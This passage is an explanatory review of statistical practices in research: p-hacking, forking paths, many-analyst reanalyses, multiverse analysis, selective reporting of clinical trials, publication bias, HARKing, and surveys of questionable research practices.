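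His description of the effort involved is less convincing. A researcher with a 61% false positive rate uses all four practices only when fewer have failed to produce a significant result. In 5% of studies the first test is significant, so she stops without using any of them. In others she only has to switch outcomes. Each additional step may seem like a reasonable second look. Even a single practice can raise the rate substantially. A rate of 12.6% is two and a half times the nominal 5%, and choosing among ten outcomes alone produces a rate of about 40%.

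Schimmack recommends that readers ignore results with p-values above 0.01. In his simulation, only about 6% of the significant results had p-values below 0.01, compared with the 20% expected from honest tests of nonexistent effects. The rule works well against researchers who stop at the first significant result, because they tend to end up just under 0.05. It works less well against those who keep looking for the smallest p-value. In the Simmons simulations with all four choices, 21.5% of experiments produced at least one p-value below 0.01, over a third of those that produced one below 0.05.

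### Is the error rate of the reported test inflated?

Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that p-hacking, optional stopping and HARKing do not usually increase the false positive (Type I error) rate (Rubin, 2023). In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) presents the disagreement as one between two philosophies of testing. He accepts that p-hacking exists, that it is a bias, and that it inflates error rates under the error statistical approach, but denies that it does so under the other approach, which he calls formal inference.

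Rubin's main example is a researcher who compares the self-esteem of men and women and gets p = 0.061. The researcher removes one outlier, gets p = 0.032, and reports only the second test. On the usual view, the researcher had two chances at a false positive, so the false positive rate could be as high as 9.8%. In practice it would be only a little above 5%, because the two samples differ by one person. Rubin holds that the rate for the reported test is exactly 5%, so his point does not depend on the size of the increase.

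He starts from the idea that an error rate is hypothetical and covers only the errors that random sampling would cause if the test's assumptions held. Bad measurements, mistaken theories and even fraud can make the researcher's conclusion wrong, but they do not change the error rate.

Each test also has its own error rate. If one brand of pregnancy test is wrong more often than another, that doesn't inflate the second brand's error rate. Rubin applies the same reasoning to the analyses with and without the outlier. Because they use different samples, he thinks they test different statistical hypotheses, even though both are about men, women and self-esteem.

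Rubin argues that the 9.8% error rate applies only to the joint claim that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. Applying it to the second test alone would be a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. If an agency tests 20 athletes for drugs and announces the one positive result, having tested the other 19 does not make that athlete's test any less accurate.

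Finally, he holds that the relevant error rate depends on the claim the researcher publishes, not on how they arrived at it. In his view, someone who hides the first test cannot publish a claim about both tests, so the 9.8% rate never applies. He adds that nobody could calculate the error rate of the whole search, because a researcher who succeeded on the second attempt might have needed ten with another sample.

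The opposing view, error statistics, comes mainly from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as wrong if it were wrong. The test therefore includes what the researcher would have reported if the data had come out differently. Rubin quotes Mayo and the statistician David Cox, who write that letting the result influence the choice of analysis alters "the procedure giving rise to the p-value". Mayo's objection applies to individual studies as well as to averages over many studies. Mayo (2016) writes that the trouble with selection is that researchers can't say they have done a good job of avoiding a misinterpretation in the case at hand. Somebody who searches through 20 independent tests will probably find a significant result even if there is no real effect, so finding one is weak evidence of an effect.

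Rubin and Mayo agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what counts as the test. Rubin places the search in what philosophers call the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a hypothesis, which has no bearing on whether it is valid. Mayo places the search in the context of justification, along with the evidence.

Rubin's 5% is how often another laboratory would get a significant result if it fixed the published analysis in advance and applied it to new data with no effect. That is why an exact replication is a fair way to check a p-hacked finding. Readers of journals usually need to know how often the original research process would produce a significant result when there is no effect. Suppose 1,000 laboratories test whether coffee helps memory, coffee does nothing, and all of them use the four choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated. About 607 will have a significant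 result to publish, not the roughly 50 that a reader might expect from Rubin's 5% error rate for each published test. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* says that perhaps the most common error of all is treating a p-value as a property of the result, whatever the context.

The comparison with athletes is also weak because each athlete's test answers a separate question, so a negative result for one is not evidence about another. The tests with and without the outlier both address whether men and women differ in self-esteem, and the researcher would have announced a difference if either had been significant. Nobody can calculate the exact error rate of an open-ended search, but that does not justify using 5% instead.

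Rubin accepts that hiding results can mislead. In an example he borrows from a cartoon, researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean and find a link with acne only for green. He thinks that if they announce that jelly beans cause acne and leave out the other 19 tests, the conclusion may be biased, provided that the missing results are real evidence of no effect and are relevant to the claim. His remedy is critical discussion, in which reviewers ask why the study used only green jelly beans. Yet he notes that the researchers could avoid the question by not mentioning the colour. Similarly, a reviewer of the first Beatles report might have asked why it adjusted for father's age, but had no reason to ask about the children's song, which the report left out. LMU Munich's *Gazing into the Abyss of p-Hacking*, the web app that accompanies Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, includes a warning that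 it is impossible to know whether any single finding is p-hacked.

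## Making a single analysis after seeing the data

A researcher can run one test, report it honestly and still have a false positive rate above 5%. Gelman and Loken (2013) made this argument in *The garden of forking paths*, partly because they thought the word "p-hacking" led researchers who had run only one analysis to assume that the problem did not concern them. "Forking paths", a phrase from the title of a Jorge Luis Borges story, now means the analyses a researcher would have run if the data had looked different.

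### One test, chosen by the data

Suppose half the students in each coffee group are men, and the psychologist has not decided how to analyse the results. She plots the scores and sees that coffee seems to have helped the men but not the women. Several of the men had come straight from early sports practice and looked tired, which would explain the difference. She tests the men alone, gets p = 0.03 and reports it. If coffee had seemed to help the women more, she would have thought of a reason to test them instead.

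If coffee does nothing, this procedure gives a significant result almost twice as often as it should. She always tests the sex with the larger gap, which also has the smaller p-value if men's and women's scores are equally spread out, so her single test is significant whenever either test would have been. The two tests are independent because the men and women are different people, so the chance that at least one is significant is 9.75% rather than 5%. Running both tests and reporting the one with the smaller p-value would have given the same rate. She has not p-hacked under Stefan and Schönbrodt's definition, because she never had a non-significant result to turn into a significant one.

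A false positive rate describes a procedure across all the datasets the experiment could have produced. If a researcher has not fixed the details of her analysis in advance, her procedure includes choosing them after seeing the data. Other data would have led her to other choices that seemed just as reasonable, and each resulting analysis is another way to reach significance. The procedure's false positive rate can therefore exceed 5%, even though she would run only one test on any given dataset.

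Gelman and Loken write the result of a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices, such as whom to exclude, what to adjust for and which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes φ in advance keeps the 5% false positive rate. One who p-hacks calculates T for many values of φ and reports the best. A researcher on a forking path calculates T only once, but chooses φ after seeing the data, so the result is T(y; φ(y)). Gelman and Loken believe most researchers work this way. Researchers who deny having tried many analyses imply that φ was fixed, but it could still have depended on the data.

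Choosing an analysis after seeing the data raises the false positive rate when whatever guides the choice is connected to the result. But if the psychologist had tested only the men because few women turned up, the rate would have stayed at 5%, since turnout is unrelated to the gap in recall.

### Red and pink shirts

Beall and Tracy reported in *Psychological Science* in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts than women at other points in their menstrual cycle. They surveyed 100 internet volunteers and 24 college students, and the pattern was significant in both samples. Gelman and Loken work through this example in the most detail.

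Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Another article in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have followed that article and left out those days. If the pattern had appeared only among the students, or only among the older women on the internet, they could have explained it by the difference in age. Three options for colour, two for the comparison days and three for the samples make 18 possible analyses.

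The rules about whom to include were also somewhat flexible. Nine of the 24 students did not meet the study's own requirement of being more than five days from the start of their period, but they stayed in the analysis.

Beall and Tracy replied that they had run the studies only to test one specific hypothesis, which came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing, but argue that one scientific hypothesis, such as that women dress in red or pink when they are most likely to conceive, can correspond to many statistical hypotheses. A researcher sees only one dataset, so each choice among these may feel like the only sensible one.

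The evidence is circumstantial. The voting study shows that the same journal accepted another set of comparison days, but not that Beall and Tracy would have switched to it. The false positive rate of their procedure depends on what they would have done with data they never had, so nobody can calculate it.

### Why tests nobody ran can matter

Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted reasoning about analyses that nobody carried out, though they acknowledge that criticising a study for such analyses may seem unfair. A p-value is a probability over datasets that might have occurred, and calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with each of them. This is why the p-value for nine wins and three losses depended on when the psychologist had planned to stop.

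One of the paper's examples lists an effect in men but not women, an effect in women but not men, and several other possibilities. Different datasets would have prompted different tests from this list, and a researcher with one dataset may run only one of them. Michael Wiebe, an economics PhD student quoted in the blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), thought the list looked like ordinary multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. The problem in the example is harder to correct, because the Bonferroni correction needs a count of tests and the researcher has run only one.

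A researcher can also insist that she would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, though readers of the published article cannot check this. If she is right, her false positive rate is 5%. Gelman and Loken find the claim implausible in most cases. They ask why she did not register the analysis if she had settled it beforehand, and they point out that similar studies make different choices.

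The researcher can also agree that other data would have led to another analysis, but say that a paper should report what was found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but a researcher who makes it can no longer use the usual argument from the p-value and has to weigh the evidence another way. In one of the experiments on responding to future events, students guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior would conclude that the true rate is more than 99% likely to be above 50%. Gelman and Loken consider that prior unsuitable because earlier attempts to show such effects had not been very successful. They add that a Bayesian should use all the comparisons in the data, including those the paper does not highlight.

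### Giving the same data to many analysts

Forking paths raise the false positive rate only if several defensible analyses give different results. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving the same data to many analysts who have no stake in the answer. These studies show how far results can spread without any p-hacking. They do not measure a false positive rate, because they compare different analysts on the same data, while the forking-paths argument is about how one analyst's choices would change if the data were different.

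In the first such study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports that each of the 29 analyses used a different statistical model. The results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a modest effect in the opposite direction.

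Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the teams tested nine yes/no hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

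*The Failure of Blobology* lists the share of teams that answered yes for each hypothesis: 84% for one, between 22% and 37% for five, and as low as 6% for others. When a third of the teams say yes, two teams picked at random will disagree about 45% of the time. Other ways of measuring brain activity have a similar problem. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found substantial variation between teams analysing measurements made with near-infrared light, particularly when they tested hypotheses about individual people.

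### Immigration and the welfare state

Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries, with the surveys conducted in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The survey asked six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions and health care. The teams had to submit their plans before running their models, and every researcher who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found. Researchers have since given this task to AI agents.

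The 71 teams produced 1,253 models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and for the yearly change in that number, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

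Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs about immigration were significantly associated with their results. The 107 analysis decisions that at least three teams had made accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and about 95% remained unexplained.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. Support for public housing differs from support for pensions, as does the number of immigrants from the change in that number. With so many combinations, he writes, it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. Much of the variation was between models run by the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. An earlier article using the same survey had already found little support for the hypothesis, so he thinks the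 project could count as a successful replication.

Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that the results still varied widely after they adjusted for which measures each team had used. They put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total. The rest came from differences within teams, which supports Engzell on the estimates but does not account for the differences in the teams' conclusions, and conclusions are what readers usually take from a paper. Teams also interpreted similar results differently, since the share of a team's tests that agreed with its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Breznau and Rinke accept that more precise hypotheses might reduce the spread, but say that nobody has the evidence to know by how much.

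### A hundred published studies

In each of these projects, the organisers chose the question and data, possibly because they expected disagreement. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) instead took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the data for each claim, giving 504 reanalyses by 457 people. The analysts could read the original article, but had to choose the method they judged best and come to a single conclusion. They then calculated one effect size to compare with the original. If the article contained several relevant results, the organisers specified details such as which data to use, so that everyone targeted the same result.

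Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 studies. Agreement with the original was more common for experiments (82% of reanalyses) than for observational studies (69%). It was no more common among analysts who rated themselves as more expert, or for studies with larger samples.

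The effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, which would be 0.15 words in the coffee experiment. That margin is strict, because with 20 students per group, chance alone typically moves an estimate by about 0.3 standard deviations. But when Aczel and colleagues widened the margin to 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.6 words, 43% of the reanalyses still fell outside it.

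Some of this spread may also come from analysts answering different questions. The claims were in ordinary language, and Aczel and colleagues could not test how much the ambiguity of this wording mattered. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the spread in effect sizes, because the organisers narrowed the task of estimating them where necessary. Some analysts may have made mistakes, although other researchers reviewed their methods.

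Reading the original article may also have affected agreement, by drawing analysts towards its method or making some of them want to find something new. The sample left out studies whose data the organisers could not obtain or whose results they tried and failed to reproduce, so agreement may be lower in the literature as a whole.

### Room for selection is not selection

When the spread of results is wide, a researcher who wants a particular result has a good chance of finding a defensible analysis that gives it. With the immigration data, researchers on either side of the debate could have published a significant result supporting their view. But the teams had no reason to prefer one answer, so their spread doesn't show how often researchers who do prefer one choose their analysis to get it.

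One hint of selection is that the reanalyses of the 100 studies found smaller effects on average. The mean effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original articles and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. If the original authors had chosen among equally good analyses without regard to the results, the reanalyses should have found larger effects about as often as smaller ones. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts small ones, or both. Publication bias could produce the same pattern, because all the original results were significant and published. A result that reached significance partly through a lucky choice of method will tend to shrink under another method, even if the authors chose the method before seeing the data.

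Planning the analysis in advance prevents selection but does not make analysts agree. The immigration teams submitted their plans beforehand and still reached different conclusions.

### Running every defensible version

A researcher who sees several defensible ways to analyze her data can run a multiverse analysis. She lists the choices she had to make and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination that makes sense, and reports all the results. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* groups this method with older practices, such as reporting results from many climate models together.

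Suppose the psychologist has three choices in the coffee experiment. She can keep or drop the student who dozed off, count or exclude misspelled words, and choose whether to adjust for how much coffee students normally drink. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. The cells show how many more words the coffee group recalled.

| | Keep the student | Drop the student |
|---|---|---|
| Count misspelled words, no adjustment | 1.5 (p = 0.12) | 1.9 (p = 0.04) |
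| Count misspelled words, adjust | 1.4 (p = 0.15) | 1.7 (p = 0.06) |
| Ignore misspelled words, no adjustment | 1.2 (p = 0.21) | 1.6 (p = 0.08) |
| Ignore misspelled words, adjust | 1.1 (p = 0.25) | 1.5 (p = 0.10) |

If she had published only the analysis with p = 0.04, readers would not have known that the other seven were not significant. The full grid also shows that coffee drinkers did better in all eight analyses. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the analyses use nearly the same students. If the coffee drinkers happened to do better by chance, that would affect all eight results.

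A specification curve shows the same results in a graph. The psychologist plots the eight estimates in order, from 1.1 to 1.9 words, with marks under each one to show which options produced it. The analyses that drop the student would cluster at the upper end, so a reader could see at once that this choice matters most. The graph is more useful when there are too many results for a table. For example, ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations.

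She can also test all eight analyses at once. She randomly shuffles the labels "coffee" and "decaf" among the students, runs the eight analyses on the shuffled data, and records the median gap. After repeating this thousands of times, she knows how often chance alone produces a median at least as large as her real one of 1.5 words. That frequency is a single p-value that doesn't depend on picking one of the eight analyses, provided she chose the eight without regard to their results.

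That condition is the weak point of both methods, because someone has to decide which versions are defensible. The psychologist could leave out the versions that keep the student, arguing that nobody should count a participant who was asleep, and every remaining estimate would be at least 1.5 words. She could also include five slightly different exclusion rules that all drop that student, so that most of the curve reflected the same decision. A critic could make a real effect look fragile by adding analyses with low power, such as testing only the men. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states explicitly that a multiverse analysis assumes all of its versions are correct.

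One person's list may also leave out many choices that other researchers would make. Breznau and colleagues simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models for the immigration question, and 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in the results. The decisions they could identify in the real teams' work explained far less, which suggests that the teams differed in ways the simulation did not include. Recruiting several analysts avoids relying on a single list, but it takes much more work and requires sharing the data.

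A researcher can't settle the matter by counting how many versions are significant, either. If the student slept through the word list, the four analyses that keep the student are wrong, and their higher p-values don't count against an effect of coffee. If the student only looked sleepy, dropping the student is hard to justify, and so is the only significant result in the grid, which depends on doing so.

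## Deciding which results and studies to report

After finishing her analyses, a researcher still chooses which outcomes to report, which hypothesis to say she was testing, and whether to submit the study at all. Readers normally see only what she reports. Measuring how much these choices distort the published literature requires a separate record that includes the unreported results and studies. Such a record exists for new drugs in the United States.

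### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in support of a new drug. Companies must specify the main outcome and the analysis beforehand, then submit the results, including the raw data, however they turn out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

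| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%).

Whether an article makes a trial look successful is partly a matter of opinion. But in all 11 disputed trials, the planned main outcome was not significant, and the article highlighted another result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned result, and two gave it less prominence.

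The drugs beat placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the complete FDA data and by 0.41, about a third more, in the journals. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give 0.37, so the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the difference, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, so the journals were also a poor guide to which antidepressant worked best.

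In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results stated plainly, a much better record than the 3 out of 36 in the earlier study. Six were never published. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and did not handle dropouts as planned. The pooled result was significant, but it would not have been under the planned analysis (p = 0.27).

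The newer antidepressants had an effect size of 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The gap disappears if the comparison includes only doses the FDA unambiguously approved, but that leaves out many of the failures, because the FDA approves the doses that did well. Turner and colleagues think laws and journal policies requiring companies to register trials publicly probably explain much of the improvement. They add that companies might have changed their behaviour anyway, because antidepressants had attracted so much criticism and so many lawsuits.

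Neither comparison can show whether the companies never submitted the missing trials or the journals rejected them. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, found two groups of studies with records of whether the unpublished ones had been submitted. The researchers who ran those studies had never submitted 97% to 99% of the unpublished ones. Journals may still be partly responsible, because researchers may not write up a result that they expect an editor to reject.

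### Outcomes that change between the plan and the article

Most trials have no FDA file, but they often have a protocol or public registry entry that names the primary outcome, the one the trial is mainly meant to test. In 2004, Chan and colleagues compared the protocols of Danish trials with the resulting articles. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018) reports that 51 of 82 trials (62%) had changed, dropped or introduced a primary outcome. According to Stefan and Schönbrodt, the articles incompletely reported 50% of benefit outcomes and 65% of harm outcomes per trial. In a companion study of Canadian government-funded trials, 42 of 48 left out at least one benefit outcome entirely.

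Later researchers have made the same comparison many times. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 70 articles that did so, covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Results varied so much across the articles that another one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. Among studies with a discrepancy, only 4% to 19% disclosed one.

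Some of these changes are drastic. One trial registered sharpness of vision after six months as its primary outcome but published the rate of short-sightedness over three years. Many are smaller, such as a change in when the outcome is measured. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials in journals on the digestive system and liver, and 32 of the 76 involved the time of measurement. A change of timing can still matter a great deal, because a researcher who measures patients at four, eight and twelve weeks has three chances to find a significant difference.

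The evidence that researchers make these changes to get significant results is mixed. In all four studies that Dwan and colleagues found on the question, the odds of being fully reported were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for significant outcomes as for non-significant ones. But the 2023 review estimates that only 49% to 66% of discrepancies favoured a significant result, and studies with a discrepancy were, if anything, slightly less likely to contain a significant result than studies without one. Some of the switching is probably due to carelessness or to sensible changes of plan that nobody recorded. A reader who sees only the article can't distinguish these from selective reporting.

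### What happened when someone told the journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so and explain why. Whenever a trial broke this rule, the team sent the journal a correction letter to publish.

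Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. This overstates the problem, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require one. The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%), but only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome. The articles also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made any treatment look better. The changes could easily have done so, because the trials planned an average of 12 secondary outcomes each, and 12 independent tests of a useless treatment at the 5% significance level produce at least one false positive 46% of the time.

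The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of five months. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* posted all seven of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. The *Annals* editors wrote that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT allows researchers to change a poor outcome if they disclose the change. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* both said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although they had found space for unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours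 per trial.

### Why significant results exaggerate effects

Leaving out non-significant results makes effects look larger than they are, even if every researcher plans one test and reports it honestly. Suppose coffee really adds 0.6 words to recall, or 0.2 standard deviations. With 20 students per group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(2/20), or about 0.32 standard deviations. The difference must be just over two standard errors, or 0.64 standard deviations, to be significant, so an experiment that correctly estimates the effect at 0.2 can't be significant.

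If journals print only significant results, every printed estimate of coffee's benefit will be at least three times too large, and the average will be about four times too large. About one in twenty of the significant results will show coffee making memory worse. Hönekopp and Linden (2022) explain in *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world* that overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a complete set of studies. But the overestimates tend to have lower p-values, so more of them get printed.

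The exaggeration depends on how easily a study can detect the true effect. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and its last column covers only significant results in the right direction.

| People per group | True effect | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 9% | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 29% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
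| 300 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 79% | 0.64 | 1.0 |

Larger samples therefore help much more here than against p-hacking. The exaggeration can also mislead the next researcher. If she reads that coffee improves memory by 0.8 standard deviations, she will calculate that about 25 students per group are enough, and her study will have very little chance of detecting the real effect of 0.2.

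### What this does to a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis can't average the exaggeration away if the missing studies all erred in the same direction. Friese and Frankenbach (2019), in *p-Hacking and Publication Bias Interact to Distort Meta-Analytic Effect Size Estimates*, simulated how far off the average would be. They generated 1,000 studies at a time, typically with about 39 people per group. Some studies had results in the expected direction but missed significance, narrowly or not so narrowly. To imitate p-hacking, the researchers made a chosen share of these results significant. They then deleted a chosen share of the studies that were still unsuccessful and ran a meta-analysis on the rest.

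With a true effect of 0.2 and no p-hacking, deleting half of the unsuccessful studies raised the estimate only to 0.26. Deleting 85% of them raised it to 0.40, and deleting 95% raised it to 0.50. The bias grows faster as more studies are deleted because even a modest number of unsuccessful studies holds the average down. A field that publishes almost none of its unsuccessful studies would therefore reduce this bias a lot by publishing a few more.

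P-hacking alone had surprisingly little effect on the estimate. When about 80% of the studies within reach of significance were p-hacked in the simulation but none were deleted, the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.24, although p-hacking had produced more than half of the significant results. The increase was small because the average still included all the other studies.

Combining p-hacking with publication bias was worse: with the same amount of p-hacking, the estimate doubled to 0.40 when 75% of the unsuccessful studies were deleted, rather than the 85% needed without p-hacking. P-hacking turns studies that would have lowered the average into studies that raise it, and publication bias removes many of the studies that would have offset them. When nearly all of the unsuccessful studies are missing, p-hacking has little effect on the estimate and can even lower it slightly. This is because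 almost all the remaining results are significant, and p-hacked results tend to fall just past the threshold, while results that are significant by luck, without p-hacking, often exceed it by more.

Selective reporting inflates a meta-analysis's estimate most when the true effect is zero. In that case, with no p-hacking, deleting 90% of the unsuccessful studies produced an apparent effect of 0.21, and deleting 95% produced 0.31. When the true effect was 0.5, the same deletions added only about 0.15. P-hacking also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it leaves more studies in the meta-analysis and clusters their results.

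Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn regard p-hacking as a greater threat to psychology than publication bias, partly because researchers who can p-hack a study to significance have no need to leave it unpublished. Friese and Frankenbach reply that the two sides measure different things, since p-hacking mainly increases the number of false positives and publication bias mainly inflates the average effect. They also think that p-hacking can sustain research on an effect that doesn't exist, because without it researchers would soon notice that their results scattered around zero and give up.

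These simulations don't show how common p-hacking or publication bias is in any real field, and they treat all p-hacking as one procedure that lowers a p-value. Hönekopp and Linden simulated four specific kinds, including optional stopping and dropping outliers. They found that p-hacking and publication bias distorted estimates of the average effect much more than estimates of how much true effects vary between studies. A badly biased literature may therefore look as consistent as a sound one. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct a meta-analysis for missing studies, but Friese and Frankenbach cite two large comparisons in which no method worked well under all conditions.

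### Is it harmful to claim a hypothesis afterwards?

HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) means claiming afterwards to have predicted a result. Researchers who do this have usually also run tests they don't report, and those tests raise the false positive rate whether or not the researcher claims a prediction. It is therefore easier to judge whether HARKing itself does harm in a case where the researcher ran only one test.

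Suppose the psychologist expects coffee to help memory and runs the one test she planned, which looks for a difference in either direction. The coffee group recalls fewer words (p = 0.01). She decides that coffee must make people too jittery to concentrate, and writes the introduction as if she had predicted this. Her false positive rate is still 5%, because she would have run and reported the same test whatever the result.

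Arguably, she has done no harm. The data fit the jitters theory equally well whether she thought of it in March or in May. Readers can also judge the theory for themselves. If it follows from earlier research on caffeine and attention, it did so before the experiment too, even though she hadn't noticed.

The opposing argument is that a hypothesis written to fit the data can't fail on those data, as a prediction could. In the version of the experiment in which students compete in pairs, if the coffee drinker wins nine pairs out of 12, the psychologist can propose that coffee drinkers win 75% of the time. That makes the results about 4.8 times as probable as they would be if coffee did nothing. If the coffee drinker wins only four, she can propose that coffee drinkers win a third of the time, which fits about twice as well as no effect. Whatever happens, she can pick a hypothesis that fits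 at least as well as no effect, so a good fit is much weaker evidence than it would be if she had named the figure beforehand. Readers who believe she named it beforehand will give the theory too much credit.

HARKing also hides failed predictions. The psychologist tested a theory that coffee helps memory and got the opposite result, but nobody else will know that the theory failed the test. If other laboratories do the same, researchers may go on accepting the theory for years because of the occasional study that supports it.

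The second argument seems stronger the more readers treat a successful prediction as a reason to believe a theory, and most scientists do. But it only counts against giving a false account of what happened. A hypothesis formed after seeing the results may well be right. If the psychologist had written that she expected coffee to help, found the reverse and then thought of the jitters, readers would have had the same data and the same idea to test, and would also have known that her first theory had failed.

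## Estimating how common p-hacking is

A published article rarely reveals that its authors p-hacked, so researchers estimate how common it is by surveying scientists about their practices and by looking for traces of p-hacking in published p-values. The surveys give higher estimates, partly because they count anyone who has ever p-hacked, while the p-value studies look at individual results.

### What psychologists admit to

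The most cited survey is by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012). They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever used each of ten "questionable research practices", a term for behaviour in the grey area between good research and misconduct. (One of the ten, falsifying data, is plainly misconduct.) They received 2,155 responses, a third of them incomplete.

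People tend to deny things they are ashamed of, so John and colleagues gave some respondents a reason to be honest. They promised to donate to a charity of the respondent's choice and said the amount would depend on how truthful the answers were. Their scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than respondents as a group predicted. Suppose a psychologist has dropped outliers after seeing how they affected her result. She probably takes her own case as a sign that others do it too, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. A colleague who has never done it expects the same of "no". Each can therefore expect the best score from telling the truth. John and colleagues told these respondents that the rule rewarded honesty, but did not explain how it worked.

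| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
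| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Leaving out some experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 42% |
| Rounding down a p-value | 22.0% | 23.3% | 39% |
| Stopping early because the result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Claiming without knowing that gender, age and the like made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

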